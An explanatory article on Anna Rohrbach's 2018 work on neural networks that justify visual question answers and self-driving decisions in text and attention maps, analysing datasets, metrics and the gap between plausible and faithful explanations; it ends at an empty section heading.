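# Anna Rohrbach's work on multimodal and textual explanations of model decisions

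## The two 2018 papers and the problem they address

Anna Rohrbach is a computer scientist who works on models that combine images and language. In 2018 she co-authored two papers on neural networks that explain their decisions. A network that labels photographs or steers a car normally outputs only a label or a steering command. It learned its behavior from examples, and nobody can find its reasons by looking at the numbers inside it. Both papers add a component that writes a reason in English and links it to part of the image.

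*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) deals mainly with visual question answering (VQA), in which a system answers questions about an image in words. In one example, the system is asked "Is this a healthy meal?" about two photographs. For one, it answers "no", gives a sentence that mentions a hot dog and toppings, and highlights the hot dog. For the other, it answers "yes", gives a sentence about vegetables, and highlights the vegetables but not the bread. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar idea to driving. Its network predicts acceleration and changes of course from dashcam video, and a text generator gives the reason, for instance that the car is slowing down "because the light is red".

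That sentence can describe the scene accurately and give a sensible reason for braking even when something else in the video caused the network's output. A passenger who hears it will still think the car slowed because of the red light.

### Rohrbach and her co-authors

Rohrbach earned her doctorate at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics under Bernt Schiele, then worked as a research scientist with Trevor Darrell at UC Berkeley. In 2023 she became professor of Multimodal Grounded Learning at TU Darmstadt ("grounded" means, roughly, that a model's words connect to things in the image or the world) and received the German Pattern Recognition Award, a prize for young scientists. In her profile at the research center hessian.AI, *Anna Rohrbach*, she lists among her interests explainable models, diagnosing bias, and building models that can learn from advice given in language. She and Marcus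 Rohrbach lead Darmstadt's Multimodal AI Lab, which, according to TU Darmstadt, aims to build models that are "human-centric, effective, trustworthy, and reliable". Her own group within the lab works toward models that can communicate with people and are grounded in reality, according to TU Darmstadt's *Multimodal Grounded Learning* page.

Anna Rohrbach is fourth of seven authors on the 2018 question-answering paper. Dong Huk Park is first, and the others are Lisa Anne Hendricks, Zeynep Akata, Schiele, Darrell and Marcus Rohrbach. Anna Rohrbach was not yet part of the project when Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2016) presented the model in *Attentive Explanations*, which had six authors. Her name is on the extended abstract that Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2017) issued under the same title. On the 2018 driving paper, she is second of five authors, after Jinkyu Kim and before Darrell,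 John Canny and Akata.

### Explanation methods before 2018

Researchers already had ways of showing which parts of an image a network used as evidence. *Grad-CAM* (2016) presents a widely applicable one. It starts from a network's score for a concept such as "dog" and works backward to the last layer that still keeps a rough spatial layout of the image. There it computes how strongly the features at each location raise the score, and it overlays the result on the image as a heat map. The method works for image classifiers, caption generators and VQA models, and in user studies it helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) presents a steering network that highlights regions of the road scene as it runs. Because a highlighted region may not influence the steering, Kim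 and Canny added a filtering step to find the ones that do.

Heat maps have no words, so the viewer has to work out what they mean. A red patch over a junction could stand for the traffic light, the car under it or the pedestrian crossing. Kim and colleagues object that such a map does not connect a specific action to a specific thing in the scene. They add that a passenger would find a spoken sentence more convenient than a replay of the map.

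Other systems explained their decisions in sentences. The early ones, in medicine and military training, mostly filled in templates. In *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016), Hendricks, Akata and colleagues say they were the first to have a deep network write free-form justifications for a visual decision. Their classifier names the species of a bird, and a text generator then completes a sentence such as "This is a western grebe because...". Five of the seven people who wrote the question-answering paper worked on this earlier one, and two of them, Akata and Darrell, also worked on the driving paper, so the 2016 paper is the direct predecessor of both.

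The generator receives features of the image and the species that the image classifier predicted, and it emits one word at a time. It is trained to predict each next word of a human-written sentence about the bird. It is also trained to produce a whole sentence w, which goes to a separate classifier that takes only text as input. The generator's reward is p(C | w), the probability that this text classifier assigns to the correct species C. The reward is higher for sentences that distinguish the species from others, so "red eye" gets a higher reward than "black back" if few birds have red eyes. The reward does not depend on which features the image classifier used to predict the species.

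Hendricks and colleagues had to use existing text. Their dataset has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with five sentences for each photograph. The people who wrote those sentences described the birds but were not asked why each bird belonged to its species. Datasets of human explanations for visual decisions did not yet exist, and supplying them was a large part of the two 2018 papers' contribution.

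Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences of five model variants on 91 images, and the full model came out best with a mean rank of 2.78 (lower is better). A variant that never received the image, and so gave the same sentence for every bird of a species, came second with 2.92. Experts will evidently accept as an explanation a good deal of text that does not depend on the photograph. In another test, Hendricks and colleagues gave the generator a false species label. Given a photograph of a cliff swallow and the label "painted bunting", it described a red belly and a blue head that the swallow does not have. With a Baltimore oriole, the same false label produced colors close to the real ones, so the image also influenced the sentence. The sentences mix what is in the picture with what is usually true of the label, and a reader cannot tell which phrase came from which source because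 the generator does not link phrases to parts of the image. A follow-up, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), splits such sentences into phrases and checks whether each phrase fits the image. This catches errors like the blue head but does not establish that the classifier relied on the features that pass.

### What the terms mean

Both 2018 systems point by means of an attention map. The network divides the image into a grid of regions and turns each region i into a list of numbers, xᵢ, that encodes what is there. It then computes a weight αᵢ for every region, such that all the weights sum to one, and hands on the weighted sum

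y = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ

to the layers that produce the answer, the driving command or the sentence. The attention map is this set of weights. Laid over the photograph, it becomes the highlight on the hot dog. Unlike a heat map that someone computes after the event, it is a working part of the network, and this is why researchers hoped it would double as an explanation. The hope has a limit that Kim and colleagues state themselves. A region outside the attended area cannot affect the output, whereas a region inside it has only a potential effect, since later layers may make nothing of what they receive.

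Kim and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of explanation by their origin. A rationalization justifies a decision after the fact, without drawing on the process that produced it. An introspective explanation is based on the internal state of the system that made the decision. They argue that either kind may help people accept a self-driving car, but that a passenger who wants to anticipate what the car will do next needs the introspective kind, because only that kind represents the causal link between what the camera recorded and what the car did. Hendricks and colleagues had made nearly the same distinction two years earlier, but deliberately chose to produce justifications after the fact instead. Their example of an introspective explanation was "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation", which is of little use to a bird watcher. In the 2016 version of the question-answering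 paper, Park and colleagues try to provide both kinds. They count the attention maps as introspective and concede that the text "may not directly reflect the model's decision process".

Where an explanation comes from is a separate question from whether it is accurate. To discuss accuracy, the field has since settled on two terms that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) did much to define in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the decision. It can have either property without the other.

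Suppose a driving network has learned from city traffic, where a car that stops at a red light usually stops behind another car. The network brakes in response to brake lights ahead, and the traffic light has no effect on it. When it stops behind a van at a red light, the text generator, trained on thousands of human sentences about stopping at junctions, produces the explanation "because the light is red". This is plausible and true of the scene, but it is unfaithful, because without the van the car would have driven through the same red light. Passengers who believed the explanation would be worse prepared for an empty junction than passengers who had heard none.

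Jacovi and Goldberg single out this type of design, in which a separate generator learns from human explanations, as one that favors plausibility without guaranteeing faithfulness. They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful reason for it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

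An introspective explanation can still be unfaithful. A generator can receive the internal state of the controller, the network that turns camera images into driving commands, and still name the wrong cause. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a claim of built-in interpretability is unproven until someone tests it, and they mention attention as a case where tests had raised doubts. They also think that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, because any explanation simplifies the computation it describes, and they would rather researchers ask how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs.

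### How the papers score an explanation

Researchers need something to compare an explanation with before they can score it. Kim and colleagues say it is currently impossible to obtain a record of the network's real reasons, so researchers have to use sentences that people write and regions that people mark. The human sentences in Kim and colleagues' work are rationalizations too, because the annotators who wrote them had watched videos of the driving but had not driven the cars.

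Four common measures compare a generated sentence with human ones. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, set out the formulas for three of them:

- BLEU counts how many of the generated sentence's words, and runs of up to four words, also occur in a human sentence, and it penalizes output that is too short. BLEU-4 is the version that includes the four-word runs.
- METEOR pairs up the words of the two sentences, accepts synonyms, shared word stems and paraphrases as matches, and lowers the score when the matching words stand in a different order.
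- CIDEr also compares runs of words, but gives more weight to rare ones. "Hot dog" counts for more than "there is a", which could go with any picture.

Anderson, Fernando and colleagues introduced the fourth measure, SPICE, in a 2016 paper of the same name. They objected to counting runs of words at all, citing the captions "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field". These share five words in a row, so the older measures score them as similar. SPICE breaks each sentence into objects, attributes and relations (girl; girl is young; girl on top of court) and scores the overlap between the two lists. Across the entries to a 2015 captioning contest, SPICE scores correlated at 0.88 with human judgments of quality, against 0.53 for METEOR and 0.43 for CIDEr. CIDEr and SPICE are still used to evaluate descriptions of traffic scenes, for example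 in *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026).

The absolute scores mean little because people describe the same image in different words. When Chen and colleagues scored a new human caption against five captions that other people had written for the same image, it reached only 0.217 out of 1 on BLEU-4. With forty captions to match against, it reached 0.471. The scores are good for ranking systems on the same data, and both 2018 papers use them that way, alongside ratings from human judges. All four formulas compare text only with other text, and none takes the image or the network as input.

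Park and colleagues use two measures to compare the network's attention maps with human ones. Earth Mover's Distance treats the two maps as equal-sized heaps of earth and calculates the least work, defined as amount times distance, needed to reshape one into the other. Identical maps have a distance of zero, and a highlight slightly off target gives a smaller distance than one on the wrong side of the picture. For rank correlation, they reduce both maps to a grid of 14 by 14 cells, rank the cells by importance, and measure how well the two rankings agree. A value of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

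Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, had introduced rank correlation to this task. They showed people blurred photographs, had them sharpen the parts they needed to answer a question, and compared the resulting maps with the attention maps of VQA models. The most accurate model had a correlation of 0.26 with the human maps, compared with 0.62 between people. A program that predicts where people look when they have no question to answer reached 0.50, mostly because its maps and the human maps both favor the center of the picture. When Das and colleagues excluded the human maps that favored the center, that program fell slightly below zero and the best VQA model scored 0.11.

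All of these measures, for both sentences and maps, reward explanations that resemble people's. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgments and reference answers can measure only plausibility, because people who could see whether an explanation fits the network's reasoning would not need the explanation. Measuring faithfulness requires experiments on the network itself, such as erasing the region that an explanation relies on and checking whether the decision changes. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) is one of the later attempts to measure it for explanations of decisions about images. The difference between plausibility and faithfulness was already visible in the 2017 abstract, where Park and colleagues compared two attention maps from their system. The map behind the written justification generally agreed better with the regions people marked than the map behind the answer did.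 They suggested that the answer's map could still help with understanding and debugging the model, though it was not necessarily the best one to show people as evidence.

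## Explaining an answer in words and by pointing at the image

Park and colleagues collected two datasets of human justifications to train a network to justify visual decisions: VQA-X, for answers to questions about images, and ACT-X, for activities in photographs. They then built the Pointing and Justification model (PJ-X), which gives an answer, justifies it in text and points to the evidence in the image with an attention map.

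### The two datasets

VQA-X has 32,886 question-answer pairs about 28,180 images, with 41,817 explanations that average fewer than nine words. The questions come from an existing VQA dataset, and many of their answers are not worth explaining. For example, someone who says a banana in a photograph is yellow can add only that it looks yellow. Other researchers had already estimated how old a person must be to answer each question, and Park and colleagues found that questions requiring an age of at least nine generally had answers worth explaining.

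VQA-X also contains 6,800 pairs of similar photographs in which the same question, such as "Is this a zoo?", has a different answer for each photograph. A generator that has only memorized what people usually say about zoos should do badly on these pairs, because the evidence differs between the photographs.

ACT-X has 18,030 images from YouTube videos, covering 397 activities, and three explanations for each image, 54,090 in all. Annotators completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because", with the true activity filled in. They had to write at least ten words and avoid naming the activity. Many of the activities are similar. For example, road biking and mountain biking both involve a bicycle and a helmet, so a good explanation has to mention the road or the mountain path. For one photograph, an ordinary description is that a man in a pink shirt is standing near a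 ball, while the explanation for "juggling" is that he has two balls in his hands and two in the air.

In both datasets the annotators knew the correct answer and explained why it was correct. They did not see any network's output, so their sentences record why a person would give that answer.

In the validation and test images, but not the training images, other annotators outlined the objects or regions that most clearly justified the answer. Park and colleagues gathered 6,000 of these annotations for each dataset. They preferred this method to that of Das and colleagues, who had people sharpen parts of a blurred photograph. With that method, someone looking for the name of a restaurant may sharpen several other buildings first, and those regions then count as evidence.

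VQA-X is still in use. *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (2025) uses it to test explanation models with altered text and images, and *ChartQA-X* (2025) extends this kind of explanation to questions about charts.

### How PJ-X works

To answer the question "Is this a healthy meal?" about the photograph of vegetables, the model uses an image network called ResNet-152, which divides the photograph into a 14 by 14 grid and describes each cell with 2,048 numbers. An LSTM, a network that processes text one word at a time, turns the question into another list of numbers. The model multiplies the question's list with each cell's list, position by position, and a few more layers turn the result into one score per cell. It converts the scores into an attention map, which it uses to compute a weighted sum of the cells. It then combines this sum with the question again and picks one of the 3,000 most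 frequent answers, in this case "yes".

This part adapts the winning entry of a 2016 VQA competition, which Park and both Rohrbachs co-authored. The main change was to combine image and question by plain multiplication instead of a more elaborate method. According to the 2016 version of the paper, the simpler model was about 30% faster and slightly more accurate (63.0% against 62.5%).

The explanation model then computes a second attention map. It turns the answer "yes" into a list of numbers and combines it with the image and question features of each cell, which gives every cell i a new score sᵢ. A function called softmax converts the 196 scores into positive weights that sum to one:

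αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s₁₉₆))

These weights are the visual pointing. The model uses them to compute a weighted sum of the image features of all 196 cells. It adjusts this sum linearly, multiplies it by the lists for the question and the answer, and passes the product to another LSTM, which writes the sentence word by word: "because it contains a variety of vegetables on the table".

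PJ-X learns to point as a by-product of learning to write explanations, without training on any regions marked by people. During training, the sentence generator predicts each next word of a human explanation. When it predicts badly, the training procedure adjusts every quantity that contributed to the error, including the scores sᵢ. If the cells that show vegetables make the word "vegetables" more probable, their scores rise.

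For VQA, Park and colleagues first trained the answering model on the much larger original dataset. They then trained the explanation model on VQA-X, either freezing the answering model or adjusting it further. For activity recognition, which involves no question, they trained the prediction and explanation parts together.

The explanation model receives the answering model's answer and shares its early image and question features, but it does not receive the first attention map, which shows how the answering model weighted the image regions to reach that answer. If the answering model had answered "yes" because of a white tablecloth, the explanation model's inputs would not directly indicate that.

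Park and colleagues acknowledge the limitation in their 2018 conference paper, where they call PJ-X a "third-person, post-hoc rationalization", like one person's account of why another person did something. They grant that such justifications would not necessarily help an engineer debug a system, but they argue that working out why someone would call a picture a calico cat is a basic problem for AI in its own right.

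### How people rated the sentences

For 1,000 test items from each dataset, three judges compared the generated sentence with a human one without knowing which was which. The table below shows the percentage of generated sentences that at least two judges considered as good as the human sentence or better. It also shows CIDEr, which measures overlap with human sentences and gives more weight to rare words.

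| Version of the model | Rating, VQA-X | Rating, ACT-X | CIDEr, VQA-X | CIDEr, ACT-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJ-X | 45.1% | 38.2% | 73.4 | 58.7 |
| Without attention for the explanation | 40.1% | 21.4% | 66.3 | 33.3 |
| Trained on descriptions | 34.5% | 22.9% | 36.2 | 20.3 |

The model trained on descriptions has the same design as PJ-X but learned from ordinary image captions. Much of what a caption describes is irrelevant to the answer, and the model's low scores are the best evidence that the new datasets were worth collecting. The earlier bird-species generator of Hendricks and colleagues, which also learns from descriptions, got a rating of 17.4% on ACT-X.

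Attention helped much more on ACT-X than on VQA-X. With 1,000 items, chance can move a rating by about three points in either direction, so the five-point gain on VQA-X is fairly modest. In the 2016 version, which used a smaller VQA-X and only 250 rated items, attention did not help on VQA-X (33.6% with it, 34.4% without).

The ratings cover only items the system answered correctly, and the explanation model received the true answer for all the figures in the table, so these results show how well PJ-X can justify a correct answer. When PJ-X used its own predictions, CIDEr fell only slightly on VQA-X, to 71.3, but on ACT-X it fell from 58.7 to 22.0. Park and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the explanations match the predictions, because an explanation for the wrong activity will not resemble a human explanation for the right one.

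Their examples of wrong answers fit this reading. PJ-X mistook a person painting the inside of a house for someone vacuuming, highlighted an object that looks like a vacuum cleaner, and wrote that he was pushing one. In a 2016 example, the system wrongly answered "no" to the question "Should we stop?", "because the light is green". Park and colleagues suggest that it had mistaken a red light for a green one. It may have, but the explanation model also received the question and the answer "no" as input. A green light is the usual reason for not stopping, so the model could have produced the same sentence whatever had caused the error.

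The paired images don't fully test whether the explanations depend on the photograph, because PJ-X receives the answer and could learn one stock sentence for "yes" and another for "no". For the zoo question, it generated one sentence about animals in an enclosure and another about zebras standing in a green field. Both sentences fit their pictures, but one could also guess them from the answers. The 2016 version has a stricter comparison, in which the question and the answer stay the same and only the image changes. The system gave the answer "airport" for two pictures when asked where each was taken, but one explanation mentioned planes and trucks and the other a baggage carousel, so the image clearly influenced those two sentences.

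In the same version, Park and colleagues also report that 29.7% of the explanations generated for VQA-X validation items were exact copies of training sentences, compared with 0.66% for ACT-X. They attribute this to the lack of variety in the VQA-X training data, which had only one explanation per question, as did the 2018 dataset. A copied sentence can still be true of a new photograph, but it is weak evidence that the model used the details of that photograph.

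### Whether the pointing shows what the system used

Park and colleagues scored the pointing by comparing both of the system's attention maps with regions that people had outlined. The explanation map had a rank correlation of 0.342 with the human regions on VQA-X and 0.393 on ACT-X. The map that the answering model had used to reach its answer had correlations of 0.221 and 0.010. The explanation map was also closer to the human regions by Earth Mover's Distance, for which lower is better, with 2.64 against 2.77 on VQA-X and 2.54 against 4.78 on ACT-X. On ACT-X, the answering model's map was further from the human regions by this measure than a map that spreads its weight evenly over the whole image (3.25).

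Park and colleagues conclude that learning to write explanations improves the model's pointing, even though it never saw an outlined region during training. On the data of Das and colleagues, the model's explanation maps correlated with people's maps at 0.396, well below the 0.62 correlation between different people's maps. Das and colleagues also found that a fixed blob in the center of every picture reached 0.458 on their validation images.

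The improvement is not evidence that the explanation is faithful. An explanation map that copied the answering model's map would have had the same correlation with the human regions, 0.221 on VQA-X. The whole gain therefore comes from shifting weight away from the map the system used to answer, toward the places where a person would look for a justification. On ACT-X, the answering model's map had almost nothing in common with the human regions, and a user who saw only the explanation map would not find that out.

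This argument is an inference from the published figures and the model's design, and Park and colleagues do not make it. It does not prove that the pointing is unfaithful. The two maps overlap. In the 2016 version, their rank correlation on VQA was 0.456, which Park and colleagues considered high. The answering model's map, like any attention map, also may not show what caused the answer. Only an experiment on the network, such as erasing the highlighted regions, could settle whether the pointing is faithful.

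The explanation map shows which parts of the image could have influenced the sentence. This helps check whether the generator used the foam in the image when it wrote about foam, or only repeated a familiar phrase. The map is about how the system wrote its justification, and users will be misled if they think it shows how the system reached its answer.

The map and the sentence can also make up for each other's weaknesses. When asked whether a man was leaning forward, PJ-X answered "yes" and its sentence mentioned only that he was riding a wave, but the map highlighted his body, which showed the lean. For "Is it cloudy?", highlighted patches of sky would have explained little to a viewer, but the sentence described the sky as clear blue.

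### Guessing whether the system was right

Park and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people notice the system's mistakes. Participants saw an image, the question, the correct answer and the system's explanation, but not the system's answer. They had to guess whether that answer was right. It was right in half of the cases.

Without an explanation, participants guessed correctly 57.5% of the time on VQA-X and 51.5% on ACT-X. With the sentence and map from PJ-X, their accuracy rose to 70.0% and 80.5%. With only a sentence, from the version without attention, it was 61.5% and 76.5%.

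These gains are large, but participants had an easy way to achieve them, because PJ-X generates its sentence to support the answer it has predicted. If the correct activity is painting and the explanation mentions a vacuum cleaner, the participant can tell that the system predicted something else without learning why. People could have scored close to 100% if shown only the predicted answer, which doesn't explain the decision.

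The test therefore shows that the explanations carry information about which answer the system gave, as they must to be useful, but it provides little evidence about whether they give the real cause of that answer. Spotting errors by noticing a mismatched answer may also be why the gain was so much larger on ACT-X. An explanation for one of 397 activities usually mentions a telltale object, whereas a sentence that supports a wrong "yes" may be harder to recognize.

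The test also differs from ordinary use, where a person normally sees the system's answer without knowing the correct one. That person would benefit from being able to tell from the explanation when an answer is doubtful, and a fluent justification of a wrong answer might make that harder. Park and colleagues did not test this.

One result suggests that better-sounding explanations are not always more useful. On VQA-X, judges rated the sentences from the version trained on descriptions lower than those from the version without attention. The version trained on descriptions still helped participants more (66.5% against 61.5%), possibly because it came with an attention map.

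### Later criticism of VQA-X

In 2021, Kayser and colleagues published *e-ViL*, a benchmark that compared four explanation models on three datasets, including VQA-X. They criticized VQA-X because many of its human explanations are trivial and a person could guess them without seeing the image. For example, if the question is what a woman is doing and the answer is "surfing", a person could probably guess the explanation "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard".

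Kayser and colleagues rebuilt PJ-X in newer software and came close to its original automatic scores. For each model and dataset, they sampled 300 items that the model had answered correctly and asked three people per item whether the explanation justified the answer, given the image and the question. They counted "yes" as 1, "weak yes" as two thirds, "weak no" as one third and "no" as 0. On VQA-X, PJ-X's explanations averaged 65.4 out of 100, and the human explanations averaged 84.5.

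A model called RVT scored 67.1. It generated explanations with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, whose only information about the image was a list of the names of detected objects. Kayser and colleagues also trained GPT-2 with no image information. On the automatic measures for VQA-X, this version came close to RVT, with a METEOR score of 18.6 against 19.2 and a CIDEr score of 49.9 against 52.5. They concluded that RVT had mostly learned which explanations tend to go with which questions and answers.

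RVT's lead over PJ-X on VQA-X is small. Its lead across all three datasets combined was statistically significant, but most of that came from a dataset of questions about film scenes, where RVT scored 61.8 and PJ-X 52.7. GPT-2 was also pretrained on a large body of text, so the models differ in more than how much image information they use. Even so, human judges rated a model that barely used the image at least as highly as one built to look for evidence in it. Across all three datasets, they marked 25.0% of PJ-X's explanations and 20.4% of RVT's as untrue to the image.

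The judges rated whether an explanation justified the answer, which a well-chosen generic sentence often does. Kayser and colleagues' own model, the best of the four, used GPT-2 and much richer image features and scored 71.5 on VQA-X. Kayser and colleagues did not measure whether any of the four models' explanations reflected how the model had reached its answer, and they named faithfulness as a problem for future work.

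## Explaining a driving decision from what the controller attended to

PJ-X generates its justification without access to the attention map it used to produce its answer. In the driving paper, Kim and colleagues connect the explanation to the attention map of the controller, the driving network. Their text generator either reuses that map or is penalized during training for using a different one. To train the generator, they first had to collect human explanations of driving.

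### The BDD-X dataset

Their Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation dataset (BDD-X) has 6,984 dashcam videos of about 40 seconds each, or 77 hours, mostly of city driving. Kim and colleagues hired annotators who knew US traffic rules on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to imagine they were driving instructors. For each thing the driver did, the annotator marked when it started and ended, then wrote separately what the car was doing and why. This produced 26,228 annotated actions, an average of 3.8 per video. One annotator wrote that the car slows down "because it's entering a school crossing zone", and another wrote that it pulls over to the left to avoid a large pothole.

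Kim and colleagues concede that these sentences are observers' rationalizations but argue that the visible evidence is usually enough. For example, a right-turn sign explains a right turn even if nobody knows what the driver was thinking. They also thought it would be hard to get drivers to report a reason for everything they did. In *NARRATE*, Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have since done something close to this on a smaller scale. Their 35 drivers in Brisbane explained 2,050 events, some while driving and some while watching the recording.

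Drivers' own accounts would solve only part of the problem, because the controller learns to imitate what human drivers did and may rely on cues that no driver used.

To check whether annotators agreed, Kim and colleagues had two people annotate the same 998 videos. Where both had marked roughly the same stretch of video, their reasons had a CIDEr score of 97.5 against each other, compared with 28.4 for reasons picked at random. In 165 clips, the two people had described the action in identical words, and their reasons scored 200.7. But a reason taken from a different video with the same action description still scored 136.7. Much of what people write about why a car stops can therefore be predicted from the fact that it stops, and a text generator can learn to make the same prediction.

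BDD-X has become a standard benchmark for explainable driving. *X-Blocks* (2026), an analysis of the language of driving explanations, uses 16,392 explanations from it.

### The controller

The controller receives the four latest video frames, sampled ten times a second, along with measurements such as the car's speed. A small image network divides the scene into a grid of 12 by 20 regions and describes each with 64 numbers. The controller computes an attention weight for each of the 240 regions, based partly on what it has stored from earlier frames. It then uses the weighted sum of the regions' descriptions to predict the car's acceleration and change of course.

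Kim and colleagues trained it to reproduce the human driver's acceleration a and change of course c. For each moment of video, the training procedure minimizes

(a − â)² + (c − ĉ)² + λH(α)

where â and ĉ are the controller's predictions and H(α) is the entropy of its attention map:

H(α) = −(α₁ log α₁ + α₂ log α₂ + … + α₂₄₀ log α₂₄₀)

Entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread. With three regions, an even map has an entropy of 1.10, the map (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has 0.80, and a map with all its weight on one region has zero. A larger λ therefore puts most of the weight on a few regions, and this sparser map is easier for a person to read.

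Sparser maps made the driving predictions worse. The mean error in acceleration was 2.29 m/s² with no entropy penalty, 2.33 with λ at 10, 2.68 at 100 and 5.02 at 1,000. The error in course changed less, from 6.06 degrees with no penalty to 6.17 at 100. The best explanations came from the controller with λ at 100, whose acceleration error was about 17% higher than with no penalty. All these errors are differences between the controller's predictions and what human drivers did in recorded video, and the controller did not drive a car.

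Kim and colleagues trained the controller first, then froze it and trained the text generator separately. The car would therefore drive the same way without the text generator, and the text plays no part in producing the decisions it explains.

### Strong and weak alignment

For each frame, the generator receives the controller's two predictions and a weighted sum of the image features. It then produces a description and a reason as one sequence, for example that the car is driving forward "because traffic is moving freely". It weights the frames separately for each word, so different words can depend on different moments of the video.

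Kim and colleagues built three versions of the explanation generator, which differ in where the weights over the image regions come from. In strong alignment, the generator uses the weighted sums that the controller computed instead of making its own attention map, so a region to which the controller gave almost no weight contributes almost nothing to the sentence.

In weak alignment, the generator computes its own map and pays a penalty if it differs from the controller's. If αᵢ is the controller's weight for region i and γᵢ is the generator's, the penalty for one frame is a constant, which Kim and colleagues set to 10, times

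α₁ log(α₁/γ₁) + α₂ log(α₂/γ₂) + … + α₂₄₀ log(α₂₄₀/γ₂₄₀)

This sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two maps, and it is zero if they are identical. Suppose there are only three regions and the controller's map is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If the generator's map is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the sum is

0.7 log(0.7/0.2) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.7) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.88 − 0.25 + 0 = 0.63

If the generator's map is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the sum is only about 0.03. Multiplying the sums by 10 gives penalties of 6.3 for the first map and 0.3 for the second, so training pushes the generator toward the second map.

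The third version, the rationalization baseline, also computes its own map, but without a penalty. It still receives the controller's predictions, so it has information about what the car is doing, but nothing makes it attend to the regions the controller used.

The controller's weights multiply every term, so the penalty is large when the generator neglects a region that the controller weighted heavily, but small when it adds one that the controller ignored. If the generator moves a tenth of its attention to a region where the controller has none, and otherwise keeps the controller's proportions, the sum is only about 0.11. In the earlier example, the network brakes for a van's brake lights and ignores the red traffic light. A weakly aligned generator could keep most of its attention on the van and still have enough on the traffic light to write "because the light is red".

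Strong alignment would make this harder but would not rule it out. Alignment restricts the image evidence the generator can use, but the generator also receives the information that the car is braking and can draw on what people usually say when a car stops. The word "red" occurs 3,979 times in the human reasons it learned from.

### Whether alignment improved the sentences

Kim and colleagues compared the generated reasons with the human ones using CIDEr-D, a variant of CIDEr. The table's columns give λ, the weight of the entropy penalty on the controller's map.

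| Version | λ = 0 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | 62.0 | not reported | not reported |
| Strong alignment | 62.2 | 63.4 | 66.1 |
| Weak alignment | 64.2 | 68.6 | 69.5 |

The best weakly aligned model scored 7.5 points more than the rationalization baseline, but its controller also had sparser attention. With λ at zero for both, weak alignment raised the score by 2.2 points. A sparser map may give the generator a clearer target, in which case some of the other 5.3 points would also come from alignment. But the rationalization baseline also uses the controller's image features and predictions, so a sparser controller might have changed its score too, and Kim and colleagues do not report that combination. The best weakly aligned model was only slightly ahead of the baseline on the other two measures: 7.3 against 6.5 on BLEU-4 and 12.2 against 12.0 on METEOR, both out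 of 100.

A video captioning model with similar attention, but without the controller's predictions, reached a CIDEr-D score of 52.7. The rationalization baseline scored more than nine points higher. Information about what the car was doing seems to have helped the generator more than alignment did at equal sparsity. This fits the annotators' tendency to give similar reasons for similar actions.

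In the human evaluation, three judges rated the reasons for 250 randomly chosen clips, and a reason counted as correct if at least two of them considered it free of errors. Weak alignment got 66.0%, the rationalization baseline 64.0% and strong alignment 62.4%. Kim and colleagues say that this supports the automatic results, but it is very little evidence. Weak alignment beat the baseline by only five clips (165 against 160), and the standard error of each rate is about three percentage points. Rating all three versions on the same clips can make a comparison more sensitive, but not enough here. Even if weak alignment and the baseline had differed on only those five clips, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

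One of their examples shows what alignment is supposed to do. A car is slowing down, and the controller's attention map covers the vehicle in front. Both aligned models mention that vehicle, and one gives the reason "because the car in front is moving slowly". The rationalization model's map doesn't cover the vehicle, and its sentence gives a right turn as the reason. The aligned sentences are very likely closer to the real cause here, but this is one example, which the authors selected.

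Kim and colleagues interpret the higher scores as a gain in plausibility. A faithful explanation can lose points on these measures. If the controller brakes because of the van's brake lights, a faithful explanation would mention them, but an annotator who saw a red traffic light would probably have written about that instead.

### Why strong alignment did worse, and causal filtering

Strong alignment ties the sentence to the controller most tightly, yet it scored below weak alignment at every level of sparsity. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller has to attend to places where something important, such as a stop sign, could be, even when nothing is there. These regions may confuse a text generator that receives them. Kim and Canny had noticed in 2017 that their steering network attended to trees and bushes where road signs commonly stand.

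If this is right, parts of the attention map reflect checks for things that aren't there, and a generator that can depart from the map writes better sentences because it can leave those parts out. That may be harmless, since passengers don't need to be told that there is no stop sign. However, the generator learns from human sentences what to leave out, so it could also omit a cue that affected the driving but that people rarely mention.

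A region that the controller attends to may have no effect on its output, so Kim and colleagues propose causal filtering, which Kim and Canny had used on their steering network. The method samples 500 points from the attention map, with more points where the weights are high, and groups nearby points into blobs. It then blacks out one blob at a time in the original image and runs the network again. A blob stays in the map shown to the user only if the steering prediction gets worse without it. On two sets of driving videos, 62% and 58% of the blobs were spurious.

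Although this tests the network itself, it can still miss causes. If a controller would brake for either the red light or the van's brake lights, blacking out only one changes nothing, so the filter would discard both.

The 2018 paper leaves causal filtering to future work, so both kinds of alignment tie the sentence to an unfiltered attention map with an unknown proportion of spurious regions. The 2017 figures come from a different network, which predicted only steering, but they are high enough to cast doubt on whether attention alone shows that a region affected the decision.

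### From explaining to taking advice

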